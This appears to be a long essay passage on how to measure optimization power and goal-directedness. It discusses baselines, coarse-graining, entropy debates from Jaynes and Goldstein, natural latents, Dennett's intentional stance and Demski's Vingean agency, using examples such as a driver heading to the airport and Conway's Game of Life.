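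But if we put a separate random reward on each of the four possible moves, all four rules are optimal equally often and they all score 1. The mouse that always finds the cheese then looks no more goal-directed than the mouse that always goes left. So this method replaces the known goal with a distribution over goals, and choosing that distribution requires deciding which things can have value. The duplicate command is a problem here too, because it raises the perfect mouse's score from 2 to 2.25 when the rewards are on outcomes.

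Larger environments have too many policies to count, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to distinguish policies that are optimal for random rewards from random policies. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a policy a probability p of coming from random rewards, the policy's score is p/(1 − p). In 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies that were optimal for some reward did this less often and tended to pass through states with more exits. In environments with completely random transitions, optimal policies were spread almost as evenly as random ones, so the classifier had little to distinguish them by.

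Xu and Rivera tested their classifier on a simulated taxi. They changed 70 to 80 of the trained taxi's actions so that it got stuck in loops, and expected its score to fall, but the score stayed about the same. It also stayed the same after they swapped actions throughout the policy in a way that preserved only where the taxi stood still. They concluded that the classifier was probably measuring how often a policy stays put. In an experiment on language models, their classifier could detect from a model's internal activity whether its training signal had come from a few words or from all of them. That shows how the model was trained, but it may not show whether the model has a goal. They acknowledge that there is no agreed list of goal-directed systems to check a classifier against.

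Xu and Rivera also discuss what to do when the baseline is too weak. Random policies are so unlike highly coherent ones that a classifier may separate them with near certainty, and the scores then become extreme and hard to compare. Their remedy is a series of baselines. They add a third kind of policy, optimal for a sparse reward that is close to zero almost everywhere, and split one large comparison into two smaller ones:

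P(policy | sparse) / P(policy | random) = [P(policy | sparse) / P(policy | dense)] × [P(policy | dense) / P(policy | random)]

Here "dense" means that every state or transition has a random reward. The logarithms of the two steps add up to the logarithm of the whole. Similarly, we could score a chess program against random legal moves and against a beginner, and we would learn much more about how well it plays from the second score.

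## A switch and its waste heat: how finely states are described

A baseline assigns probabilities to states, so it depends on which states we distinguish. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* gives an example. A single switch determines whether the world is saved (1) or destroyed (0), and you don't know how it is set. You can force it to 1, but the second law of thermodynamics requires you to put one bit of entropy somewhere else, for instance by radiating a photon of waste heat into space. Entropy here is the logarithm of the number of states something could be in. You care a lot about the switch and not at all about the photon, so Yudkowsky says that entropy relative to your preferences has gone down, although physical entropy hasn't.

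We can model this with two bits, one for the switch and one for the photon. The photon's bit starts out blank, meaning we know its value, say 1. The operation swaps the two bits.

| Switch and photon before | Switch and photon after |
| --- | --- |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The switch and photon together still have two possible states. The switch has gone from two possible values to one, while the photon has gone from one to two. If both settings were equally likely beforehand, forcing the switch to 1 scores 1 bit. Forcing a second switch would take a second blank bit, because the photon that served as the first now has an unknown value.

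Yudkowsky thinks we can optimize only because our preferences "neatly compartmentalize the universe" into variables we care about and everything else. Judging by the model, we need less than this. Suppose somebody cares only about whether the two bits match, so both bits matter to them. The swap doesn't help this person, because the bits match in one of the two possible cases both before and after it. But a reversible operation that flips the photon's bit whenever the switch is at 0 would help. It turns (0, 1) into (0, 0) and leaves (1, 1) alone, so the bits always match.

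Nobody can guarantee a target that consists of one joint state, such as "both bits at 1", because a reversible operation can't take two starting states to the same final state. The target needs at least as many joint states as there are possible starting states. Our preferences therefore have to ignore some differences between states, but they needn't divide the world into variables that matter and variables that don't.

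### Liouville's theorem

The same counting applies to physics in general. Physicists represent the exact state of a system as a point in phase space, which has a dimension for every coordinate of every particle's position and momentum. Liouville's theorem applies to closed systems that obey Hamiltonian mechanics, the standard formulation of classical physics without friction. As every point in any region of phase space moves according to these laws, the region's shape may change greatly, but its volume stays the same.

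This is a stronger claim than that physics is reversible. In the discussion thread *[SEQ RERUN] The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, somebody asked why we can't build a freezer that halves the velocity of every particle. Halving is reversible, so it loses no information. But with ten particles moving in three dimensions, it would divide the phase-space volume by 2³⁰, or about a billion, and Liouville's theorem forbids that in a closed system. The answer in the thread was that the known laws of physics happen to be Hamiltonian, which people discovered.

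The blog post *Jaynes on Entropy* draws the practical consequence that a machine can take every state fitting description A to some state fitting description B only if B has at least as much volume as A. This is a problem for Flint's definition, which requires a broad basin of starting states to lead to a small target. Flint wants to analyse complete physical systems. If such a system is closed and Hamiltonian, and every state in the basin ends up in the target and stays there, the target must have at least as much phase-space volume as the basin, so the system is not an optimizing system when size is measured by that volume.

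Flint's examples work because they cover only part of a system or describe it incompletely. If friction halves the area covered by the possible positions and velocities of a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley every ten seconds, that area shrinks by a factor of a billion in five minutes. The molecules of the ground and the air gain possible states, which offsets the loss. A growing tree takes in sunlight and gives off heat, so it is also only part of a system. Full-grown trees look like an astronomically small target because the count includes arrangements of atoms but ignores how fast the atoms move.

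Suppose Filan's bottle cap is changed so that it lets water molecules into the bottle but never out, and the bottle stands in a sealed cupboard a thousand times its size. From almost any starting arrangement, all the water ends up in the bottle, so this cap would meet Flint's definition. It would also be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* calls a pressure demon, a device that blocks molecules from one side only and so builds up a pressure difference that could drive an engine. Confining each molecule to a thousandth of the space removes about 10 bits of uncertainty about its position. A real cap would have to add at least as much uncertainty elsewhere, for example by burning fuel and giving off heat.

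Even then the result might not last. *Defining optimization* lists ergodic systems among its difficult cases. Trajectories in these systems eventually spread out over the whole state space, so in a sense nothing can stay optimized. Dovetail answers that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory. That seems right, and it means the observer also has to choose a period of time.

### When the grain changes the score

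The switch example also shows exactly when a coarser description changes the number of bits. Suppose all four joint states are equally likely, only the switch matters, and it ends up at 1. Each row below groups the joint states into cells differently or gives the cells different probabilities.

| Cells | Probability of each cell | Probability of doing as well | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four joint states | 1/4 each | 1/2 | 1 |
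| Switch at 1; switch at 0 | carried over: 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1 |
| Switch at 1; (0, 0); (0, 1) | carried over: 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Switch at 1; (0, 0); (0, 1) | counted afresh: 1/3 each | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| Switch at 0; (1, 0); (1, 1) | counted afresh: 1/3 each | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| Photon at 1; photon at 0 | carried over: 1/2 each | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, each cell contains one state in which the world is saved and one in which it is destroyed. Neither cell is better than the other, so no outcome counts as a success under this description.

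A coarse-graining leaves an outcome's score unchanged if it meets two conditions:

1. The probability of each cell is the sum of the probabilities of the states in it.
2. No cell contains both a state at least as good as the outcome and a state that is worse.

Under condition 2, the states at least as good as the outcome make up whole cells. Under condition 1, those cells have the same total probability as the states inside them. The formula uses only this total, so the score is the same.

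When an observer merges the outcome with a worse state and counts the whole cell as a success, the score can only fall, as it did when we merged cup B with cup C. A description that gives the right score for one outcome may give the wrong score for another. For example, merging cups C to H doesn't change the score when the marble is in B, but it does when the marble is in D. To give the right score for every outcome, a description should merge only states that tie.

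Adding detail doesn't change the score under the same conditions. If we also recorded the photon's direction and colour, the switch would still score 1 bit. So once we have a target and a baseline over detailed states, how finely we describe the states doesn't affect the score. It matters when somebody has only a coarse description and counts its cells as equally likely, which is the same problem as in the cube factory.

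Liouville's theorem gives us a reason to use a natural baseline, in which cells are measured by volume instead of counted. If a system's exact state is equally likely to be anywhere in the region of phase space with a given energy, that remains true as the system changes. But this baseline makes almost everything look optimized. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2019) explains that thermal equilibrium usually takes up more than 99.99% of the available volume, and that the remaining share shrinks exponentially as the number of particles grows.

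When a cup of tea has nearly finished cooling in a sealed room, the room's entropy might be below its maximum by only one microcalorie divided by room temperature, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ joules per kelvin. The chance of finding the room at least that far from equilibrium is roughly 1 in 2^(1.5 × 10¹⁵). If somebody wanted the tea slightly warm, this state would score about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ bits, and a chess program running in the same room could win every game without noticeably changing the total.

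### Two kinds of argon

Physicists also dispute whether entropy belongs to a system or to someone's description of it. In Ludwig Boltzmann's definition, entropy is proportional to the logarithm of a macrostate's phase-space volume. A macrostate is a set of exact states that share a few large-scale properties, such as temperature and pressure, and the dispute is over who chooses those properties.

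Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which differ only in that A2 can pass through an undiscovered element called Whifnium. A box has half a mole of A1 on the left of a partition and half a mole of A2 on the right, and somebody removes the partition. Today's physicists, who can't tell the two kinds apart, would say that argon has mixed with argon and that the entropy hasn't changed. After the discovery of Whifnium, they would say that the entropy has risen by R ln 2, or 5.8 joules per kelvin, even if every atom followed exactly the same path in both cases. The increase corresponds to one bit per atom, for the information about which side the atom came from.

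A piston made of Whifnium, an imaginary element, lets one kind of argon (A2) through but not the other (A1), so A1 pushes on the piston as it expands. A second piston, made of another imaginary element, lets A1 through but not A2. At 300 kelvin the two pistons together extract about 1,700 joules of work from the mixing. This seems normal to someone who knows about the two kinds of argon, but looks like a violation of the second law to someone who doesn't, because heat turns entirely into work while the gas seems not to change. If A2 were itself a mixture of two kinds, a third person who knew this could trick them both.

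Jaynes concludes that two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same exact state without either being mistaken. On his view, the second law means only that nobody can reliably reduce entropy by manipulating the chosen variables. He denies that this makes entropy subjective, since the number of fish you can catch is also an objective fact, yet it depends on how much you know about fish. McGlynn (2025) complains that physicists have largely forgotten Jaynes's treatment. However, *The Gibbs Paradox and Particle Individuality* (Dieks 2018) reports a consensus that the thermodynamic version of the Gibbs paradox is not mysterious, because in any real situation one can either separate the two gases or not.

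Goldstein and colleagues defend the opposite view. Heat doesn't flow from cold to hot in distant stars where nobody is watching, so they see no reason for the explanation to mention observers. They also consider a closed room containing a battery-powered heater, when we don't know whether the heater is on. Ten minutes later the room's entropy is either high or low, but if we calculate it from our own uncertainty, we get a value in between, which is wrong in both cases. By Liouville's theorem, if we update our probabilities exactly as the laws of motion require, the entropy calculated from them never changes, so it can't be the entropy that rises when tea cools.

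But somebody also has to choose the macrostates in Boltzmann's definition. Goldstein and colleagues admit this, and accept that the choice depends partly on human nature. They think Boltzmann's entropy still gives an objective answer to a question that interests human beings, and that the arbitrariness matters less as the number of particles grows. That last point is true if we only move the boundaries between cells a little. Doubling the precision of an energy measurement, for example, changes the total entropy by about one bit, which is negligible for 10²³ particles. But adding a new variable can make a large difference. In the argon example, the disagreement is one bit per atom, so it grows with the system.

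Other attempts to find an objective boundary between large-scale and small-scale properties have had little more success. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) puts the burden of proof on anyone who believes in such a boundary. In *Coarse-Grained Quantum Thermodynamics*, Rubino, Brukner and Manzano (2026) find that limited instrument precision often changes the conclusions one draws from thermodynamic quantities.

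The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Jaynes, like Goldstein and colleagues, takes entropy to depend on a choice of variables. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, compare this choice to a reference frame in special relativity. Someone who has the right pistons and someone who doesn't can agree on how much work each could extract. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, also think the choice between "objective" and "subjective" is too crude. In the terms used here for optimization, entropy is relative to a parameter.

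The concept of entropy doesn't determine whether to distinguish A1 from A2, but an optimization target does. If somebody wants A1 on the left and A2 on the right, the description must distinguish them, but if they only want the box at 20 degrees, it needn't. The target therefore determines how finely to describe states, although an observer can't choose a target that depends on differences they don't know about.

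### Disorder and death as targets

Flint did not count the universe as an optimizing system because disordered states already make up nearly the whole basin. Reaching a target reliably does not make a system a strong optimizer if the target is easy to reach. If equilibrium takes up 99.99% of the volume, reaching it scores about 0.00014 bits.

How large a target "dead" is depends on what the word means. For an animal it is a large target, because far more arrangements of the animal's atoms are dead than alive. It can be a very small one in Conway's Game of Life, a simulated world on a grid where every square is either live or dead. At each step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. On a 10-by-10 grid, 5,051 boards have at most two live squares, and all of them are empty after one step. If "dead" means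 that the board is empty, it is a single state, so reaching it from one of these boards, chosen at random, scores 12.3 bits.

This narrowing happens even in the most detailed description, because the Game of Life isn't reversible. Once the board is empty, nothing on it shows which of the 5,051 boards came before. In a closed Hamiltonian system, narrowing at that level of detail is impossible.

But if we count the empty board as an optimizing system, we also have to count a board containing any pattern that doesn't change. For example, a block is a two-by-two square of live cells that stays the same forever. If someone adds a single live cell far from the block, that cell dies at once and the board again contains only the block. So "this block and nothing else" is also a small target that the board reaches from many starting points. The block does nothing to bring this about, because a lone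 cell dies whether or not there is a block elsewhere. We can avoid crediting the block by describing it and the rest of the board as separate systems, but then we have to decide where to draw the boundary between them.

The block itself is good at repair but bad at defence. If we delete one of its four cells, that cell grows back in one step. If we add a live cell touching one of its sides, the whole board is empty four steps later.

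The size of "dead" as a target also depends on the baseline. A murderer who wants a healthy person dead by tonight is aiming at a huge share of the possible arrangements of that person's atoms, which suggests a score close to zero. But if the person had a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying today anyway, the murder scores 16.6 bits against that chance, which is clearly the right baseline here.

### Descriptions that predict themselves

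If the dynamics of a system favoured one way of grouping its states, observers would have less to choose. One proposal is to look for groupings where, once we know which cell the system is in, further detail doesn't improve our predictions of which cell it will enter next. Mathematicians call such a grouping lumpable. To test for this, we check whether all the states in a cell have the same probability of moving to any given other cell.

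For example, a walker moves around a ring of four places called north, east, south and west. At each step the walker stays put with probability 0.8 and moves to each neighbouring place with probability 0.1. There are 15 ways to group the four places, and seven of them are lumpable. Grouping "north" against "everywhere else" is not lumpable, because a walker who is elsewhere might be next to north or opposite it, and that affects the chance of arriving there. But "north or east" against "south or west" is lumpable, and so is "north or west" against "south or east". In both, the walker stays in the same half with probability 0.9 at each step. The ring looks the same from every place, so its dynamics can't favour one of these two divisions over the other. Putting all four places into one cell is also lumpable, and makes the future cell perfectly predictable, but it gives no information about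 where the walker is.

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, avoid the empty grouping by starting from something an observer wants to predict. For example, we can't predict the next position of a particle moving at constant velocity from its present position alone; we also need its velocity. Shalizi and Moore group together all past observations that give the same probabilities for future ones. They show that this is the coarsest grouping that keeps everything useful for prediction, and that the current group is always enough to predict later ones. Given the initial observations, the dynamics completely determine the grouping.

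Different initial observations generally give different groupings. Shalizi and Moore treat this as an advantage, because it explains how a description of a fluid by its local densities and one by only its overall temperature and pressure can both be correct. They write that "Nature has no preferred questions", but they suggest preferring descriptions that use their information efficiently. In their example, 87% of the information in the energy of a small sample of argon helps to predict its future, compared with 50% of the information in the exact state of the atoms, although the first figure is for millisecond steps and the second for nanosecond steps. Efficiency is a reason to prefer some descriptions to others, but it can't decide between the two halves of the walker's ring, which are exactly equal in efficiency.

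### Natural latents

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell propose a different condition, which comes closer to picking out a single description. They look for a variable that summarizes what separate parts of a system have in common, and call it a natural latent. With two parts, X₁ and X₂, an exact natural latent meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know the variable, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
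- **Redundancy.** We can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a large body of gas nearly meets both. We can estimate it very accurately from either half of the gas, and once we know it, studying the molecules in one half teaches us almost nothing more about those in the other.

If two observers' variables each meet both conditions, the observers can differ only in how they label the values. Suppose one observer's variable M satisfies mediation and the other's variable R satisfies redundancy. Once M is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. But R is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, and two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. So M determines R. If both variables meet both conditions, the same argument with the roles swapped shows that R determines M.

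This result does establish agreement between observers, but it assumes that they divide the system into the same parts and assign the same probabilities to what those parts do. A natural latent also may not exist. For example, if two coins show the same face 75% of the time, with all four combinations possible, no variable meets both conditions exactly. The only variable that could be worked out from either coin alone is a constant, which doesn't explain why the coins tend to match.

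Natural latents give a reason to describe the world by Yudkowsky's switch rather than his photon. Whether the world has been saved makes a difference almost everywhere, so observers in different places could all find out how the switch was set. The photon's bit is carried only by that photon as it leaves the galaxy. But people also aim at things that leave no widespread traces. Someone who wants to protect the only copy of a password has a definite target, and the password's value to them depends on nobody else being able to work it out.

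### Variables that agents can control

We could instead distinguish states according to what an agent can do. Maxwell took this approach to heat, which he regarded as energy that we can't direct as we please. Robertson and Prunkl describe several modern versions. In each, we fix a list of operations and work out which changes of state they can bring about. The agent needn't be human, and whether it can carry out an operation is a fact about the agent and its equipment. The argon example fits this approach, because the distinction between A1 and A2 becomes useful exactly when someone gets a piston that responds to it.

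But the list of operations can change while the system being described stays the same. Maxwell thought people might one day handle individual molecules, and they now can. Robertson and Prunkl deny that this threatens the second law, since there are good reasons to think nobody could build an engine that beats the law's limits on efficiency. This ability does change which states are useful for an agent to distinguish, though.

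Knowing what someone can control also isn't enough to identify their target. In the two-bit model, there are six ways to choose two of the four joint states, and for each choice some reversible operation is certain to produce one of the two. Someone who could perform all of these operations could force the switch to 1, force it to 0, or make the bits match. Their abilities would be the same in each case, so only what they did would show which result they were aiming at. If the system under study is itself the agent, we also have to say where it ends and its surroundings begin before we can list what it controls.

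## A driver on the way to the airport: what the observer already knows

Two observers can agree on a system's target and on how to describe its states, and still know very different amounts about how the system works. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines that a friend is driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't tell which way his friend will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He can predict this without knowing where the journey starts, as long as he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way.

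Suppose the journey has ten junctions with three options at each, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible routes, and 27 of them end at the airport. A driver who turned at random would have a 27 in 59,049 chance of arriving, or 1 in 2,187, so arriving scores 11.1 bits. Identifying one route among all 59,049 takes about 16 bits. Knowing the destination provides about 11 of them, and the other 5 are needed to identify which of the 27 successful routes the driver takes. The passenger knows the destination but has no map, so he can't use those 11 bits to rule out any turn.

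Yudkowsky's beliefs about chess players work the same way. He would guess the same next move for Garry Kasparov as for a weaker grandmaster, because he isn't good enough at chess to tell their play apart. His belief that Kasparov is better changes only his prediction of who will win.

A commenter objected that a pinball's path is also very hard to calculate, yet we know the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether gravity is "really such a genius". Another commenter answered with a simplified machine, in which the ball runs through tubes and goes left or right at random at each fork. If we know the probabilities at every fork, we can work out that the ball will reach the bottom. The passenger can't predict his arrival from his probabilities for each junction. He gives each option a probability of one third, and if he treated the turns as unrelated to the layout of the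 streets, he would expect to miss the airport 2,186 times out of 2,187. He expects to arrive because he thinks his friend's turns depend on where the airport is.

This distinguishes the driver from the pinball only for someone who knows as little as the passenger. A neighbour who knew the streets and the driver's habits could predict each turn and work out from them where the car would end up, as we do with the ball.

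### Surprise with and without the driver

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky accepts this kind of dependence when he describes his test for when to use the intentional stance as epistemic. If the neighbour can predict the whole journey from "she always takes the ring road", adding that the friend wants to reach the airport doesn't improve the prediction.

Yudkowsky also describes how an observer's own ability affects what seems impressive. A solution that is obvious to a person might be very hard for a chimpanzee to find. The person sees the solution as likely, and so not much of an achievement. Yudkowsky thinks this is one reason people say that machines still aren't intelligent. Observers also differ in what they count as one achievement. Deep Blue's programmers had finished their work of winning once they had written the program, but the program has to search for good moves in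 every game. Yudkowsky keeps impressiveness separate from optimization power, because defining impressiveness would require saying a lot about human beings.

The probability of arriving therefore depends on which question we ask.

| Who or what the probability describes | Probability of arriving | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A driver who turns at random | 1/2,187 | 11.1 |
| A typical visitor who follows the road signs (say) | 0.8 | 0.32 |
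| The friend, according to the trusting passenger (say) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The friend, according to someone who knows the route she will take | 1 | 0 |

Only the first two rows are baselines, because they leave the friend out. The last two measure how surprised somebody would be when the friend arrives, so a low number there is a sign of confidence that she would arrive.

The rows for random turning and for the trusting passenger also show how strongly an arrival supports the view that the driver was heading for the airport. An arrival is about 2,165 times (0.99 × 2,187) more probable if she was heading there than if she was turning at random. An observer who had put the chance that she was heading there at 1% should raise it to about 96%.

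### Agency that disappears on inspection

*Vingean agency* (Demski, 2022) bases a concept of agency on the passenger's position. The concept is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who discussed how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than oneself. Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He can't work out what she will do, so he can narrow his expectations only by asking what would serve her goals. He doesn't need a separate model of her beliefs, because he doesn't think she is wrong about anything. If Alice wants cheese and turns left, Bob concludes that there is probably cheese on the left.

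If Bob comes to understand more than Alice does, her Vingean agency disappears, because he can predict her without thinking about her goals. Demski suggests a spectrum based on how much the observer knows. He places Yudkowsky's measure at the end where the observer is ignorant, and Flint's definition at the end where the observer knows the whole system and can predict its course. A single observer can also move along the spectrum. Demski knows how ants find the food in his house, so for him they have very little Vingean agency. Most of the time, though, he finds it easier to ignore the details and expect the ants to find the food.

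One commenter didn't see why this was a problem. We can predict that a helium balloon will rise by comparing densities. With enough computing power we could predict the same thing from the motion of every molecule, and this wouldn't cast doubt on density. Demski replied that his worry was about expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice. It usually describes agents from the viewpoint of somebody who already knows all their choices, even choices they will never face. It therefore makes no predictions and has no clear connection to optimization. That is a fair complaint about the theory, but the balloon example still seems to answer the more general worry, because a concept can apply even when an observer has no use for it.

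Another commenter suggested that the spectrum depends on the predictor's computing power, so that a system can look like an agent to a predictor with little computing power and not to one with plenty. Agency is then relative to the amount of computing power assumed, and two people with very different computers could agree on whether a system looks like an agent at any given amount.

### Forgetting the driver

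Demski has since raised a more specific objection to Yudkowsky's baseline. If we drew possible journeys at random from the passenger's actual beliefs, the friend would turn unpredictably at every junction and still reach the airport on nearly every journey, because the passenger believes that she knows the way. To get the figure of 1 in 2,187, we have to remove this belief and keep everything else he believes about the car and the streets. In general, we would have to know which of his beliefs are about the agent. Demski suspects that any exact procedure for removing those beliefs would need an agency detector, some way of recognizing agents before the measurement starts. We could then use the measure to confirm that a suspected agent is one, but not to find agents in the first place.

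People seem to choose a baseline quite well in ordinary cases. To judge how good a friend is at finding her way, we imagine a typical person in her place. But her score depends on the baseline, and the friend who scores 11.1 bits against random turning scores only 0.32 bits against the typical visitor.

The score also depends on where we think the agent ends. Suppose the friend is just following a satnav. If we remove the satnav's directions and leave the friend to guess, the car arrives once in 2,187 tries, so the satnav scores 11.1 bits. If we instead keep the directions but replace the friend with a driver who ignores them and turns at random, the friend scores 11.1 bits. Each score is reasonable, but adding them would count the same 11.1 bits twice and give 22.2.

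Demski's alternative uses the observer's actual beliefs, without removing any. Alice *endorses* Bob's choice as serving a goal if, once she learns what he has chosen, she would choose the same thing in pursuit of that goal. At a junction, the passenger doesn't know which way the airport is. After seeing his friend turn left, he would turn left too if he were driving to the airport, so by this test he regards her as heading there.

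The test gives a yes or no instead of a number of bits, though Demski suggests a way to rank agents. If Alice would still follow Carol's advice after hearing Bob's, but wouldn't follow Bob's after hearing Carol's, she trusts Carol more. The test depends even more on the observer than Yudkowsky's measure does. Someone who knows a faster route wouldn't copy the friend's turn, and so wouldn't regard her as an agent trying to arrive as early as possible, even if she was doing her best. Children raise a similar problem, since they are clearly agents even though adults do most things better. Demski would judge a child from the viewpoint of an observer with less information or less time to think. This probably gives the right verdict about children, but somebody has to decide how limited the imagined observer should be.

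### Dennett's Martians

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent really has beliefs and desires. He then considers the lectern in his lecture room. We could predict its behaviour perfectly by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would do nothing. With people and chess computers, the intentional stance often gives us predictions that we couldn't get in any other practical way. Dennett also asks what happens if we remove the observer's limits altogether.

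This makes it sound as if people have beliefs only because nobody is clever enough to predict them by other means. A good engineer doesn't need to think of a thermostat as wanting anything. The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed the point by imagining Martians to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They are Laplacian predictors, named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined predicting the entire future from the laws of physics and the exact present state of the world. They see Wall Street as a cloud of particles, and can work out days in advance what marks will appear on the paper tape that records the closing Dow Jones average, without ever thinking about brokers or bids. If we have no beliefs from their point of view, then whether we have beliefs seems to depend on who is observing us.

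Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a pattern that is really there. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers move on the telephone and how his vocal cords vibrate. But countless other movements, even those of a different person, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't know this has missed something about the market, just as someone who doesn't know that different spark plugs fit the same socket hasn't understood the engine. Dennett later developed this idea into his test of compression.

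Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human being. Mrs Gardner learns on the telephone that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human observer predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only by calculating a huge number of interactions, including the braking at a junction five miles away that prevents a collision. To a Martian who knew nothing about beliefs and desires, the human being's success would look like magic. Dennett admits the story is flawed, because a Martian who competes with a human being is already treating that person as a rational opponent. He thinks any beings who theorize and communicate have to see at least themselves in this way.

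The broker example shows that someone can predict everything that happens and still overlook what would have happened otherwise. But the Martians could still use physics to calculate which other finger movements would have placed the order, and sort the movements by their results, without mentioning a belief. Dennett says that we can describe the pattern only from the intentional stance. This seems too strong for the driver, since "the car reaches the airport from all these houses" mentions only a car and some places.

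*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a better reason for keeping the language of goals. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different signals, and these behaviours probably share no physiological feature that its other behaviours lack. We can group them by describing them all as attempts to get food, but no single chemical explanation covers the same group. On this argument, though, the value of the grouping depends partly on whether it serves our interests.

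Readers of Dennett disagree about how objective his position is. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarizes it as the view that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance predicts the system for a given observer. In *True Believers*, Dennett calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon" and thinks it would be intolerable if something were a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He thinks people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that its success doesn't depend on their choice. He also accepts that two interpretations of the same person may work equally well, in which case he thinks there is no further fact about which is correct.

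### If you know everything

The same dispute arose in 2023 in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Garrett Baker found it strange that learning how an agent works should make its results less optimized, or that an optimization algorithm should stop being one for the person who wrote it. Altair replied that Yudkowsky's measure is based on how surprised you would be if you believed that no optimization process was present, not on how surprised you are given everything you know. Baker still objected that "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer!"

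In Altair's reply, someone who knows the friend's route in advance isn't surprised when she arrives, but can still calculate that turning at random would reach the airport once in 2,187 tries. Knowing about the friend changes the last two rows of the table but not the first two.

Complete knowledge causes a different difficulty if the baseline is what the predictor would expect without the friend. Suppose a Laplacian predictor knows that if she were ill, a particular stranger would drive, and knows every turn he would make, and therefore whether the car would arrive. The baseline probability is then 1 or 0, so the friend's score is zero or infinite, respectively, and no score in between is possible.

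Baker also objected to the form of the measure. He imagined someone defining an atom by how much the hypothesis "an atom is happening" helps to predict the world, and doubted that this could ever lead to a theory of atoms. Altair answered that Yudkowsky's formula measures optimization but doesn't define it, just as objects have length but aren't defined by having it. For Altair, a system optimizes when its state moves up an ordering, and the bits only measure how much it optimizes. This definition doesn't involve anyone's probabilities, but the ordering still has to come from somewhere.

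Another commenter thought the comparison with length failed, because length seems to be a feature of the world itself, whereas probabilities belong to somebody's picture of the world. The commenter saw the same problem in thermodynamics. If entropy reflects our uncertainty, as Jaynes held, we seem to be saying that ice cubes melt because we become less sure of their state.

Altair's answer was to use the Kolmogorov complexity of the physical state. An ice cube is less complex in this sense than the same amount of liquid water, and Altair called this "a fact about the territory and not our maps". He was working on the idea that a system is objectively being optimized when the complexity of its state falls, but hadn't finished the mathematics.

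This idea has two problems besides the choice of programming language. In a closed system with reversible laws, we can recover the exact earlier state by running the laws backwards from the later one. The earlier state therefore can't be much more complex than the later one, since the extra program only has to contain the laws and the number of steps. Specifying a billion steps takes roughly 30 bits. A large fall in complexity is possible only in part of a system or under a coarse description, so somebody has to choose the part or the description.

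The other problem is that many targets aren't simple. The airport's coordinates are no shorter to write down than those of a car park on the other side of the city. A portrait painter makes a canvas more complex, and someone who covers the portrait with white paint makes it simpler, but both may be doing what they set out to do.

### Many starting points, one destination

A better reply to Baker uses the predictor's abilities instead of limiting them. The predictor can calculate what would happen from a different starting point as well as what actually happens. Yudkowsky's example already included this, since he would be just as confident of reaching the airport if his friend lived somewhere else in the city.

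A driverless car that replays a recording of the friend's ten turns would take the same route as she does on the actual journey, and the predictor foresees both arrivals with certainty. The predictor then calculates what each car would do from 100 other houses. The friend might reach the airport from 97 of them. The recorded turns suit only the original house, and if they do no better elsewhere than random turns, the driverless car has about a 4% chance of getting there from at least one of the 100. The predictor can therefore tell the two cars apart without being surprised by either. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* made a similar point from control theory, that we can recognize a control system from the outside because its result stays the same while its actions vary.

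We are already in the predictor's position with the program in *The ground of optimization* that computes the square root of 2. One version repeatedly replaces an estimate x with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Starting from 100, it reaches 1.4142 after nine steps. We can predict every number exactly, and the program is still an optimizing system in Flint's sense.

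The predictor can even recover the 11.1 bits by running all 59,049 sequences of turns from the friend's actual house and counting the 27 that reach the airport. That count depends on the layout of the streets, not on anything the predictor doesn't know, so a passenger with a good enough map would also get 27. Counting every sequence equally is still a choice, but observers who know very different amounts can make the same choice.

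*Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* (2022), by Demski and three colleagues, questions whether Flint's approach avoids the observer. Only one course of events ever happens, and the others are mere possibilities. Two of the four think that possibility, like probability, always depends on what somebody knows. If so, the set of possible states and the size of the target within it both depend on an observer, and Flint's definition is roughly equivalent to Yudkowsky's. The four also find it puzzling that a good optimizer makes its own target large if we measure the target's size by how likely the system is to end up there. They think this is easier to handle when an agent may or may not be present, because we can then use the probability of reaching the target given that the agent is absent.

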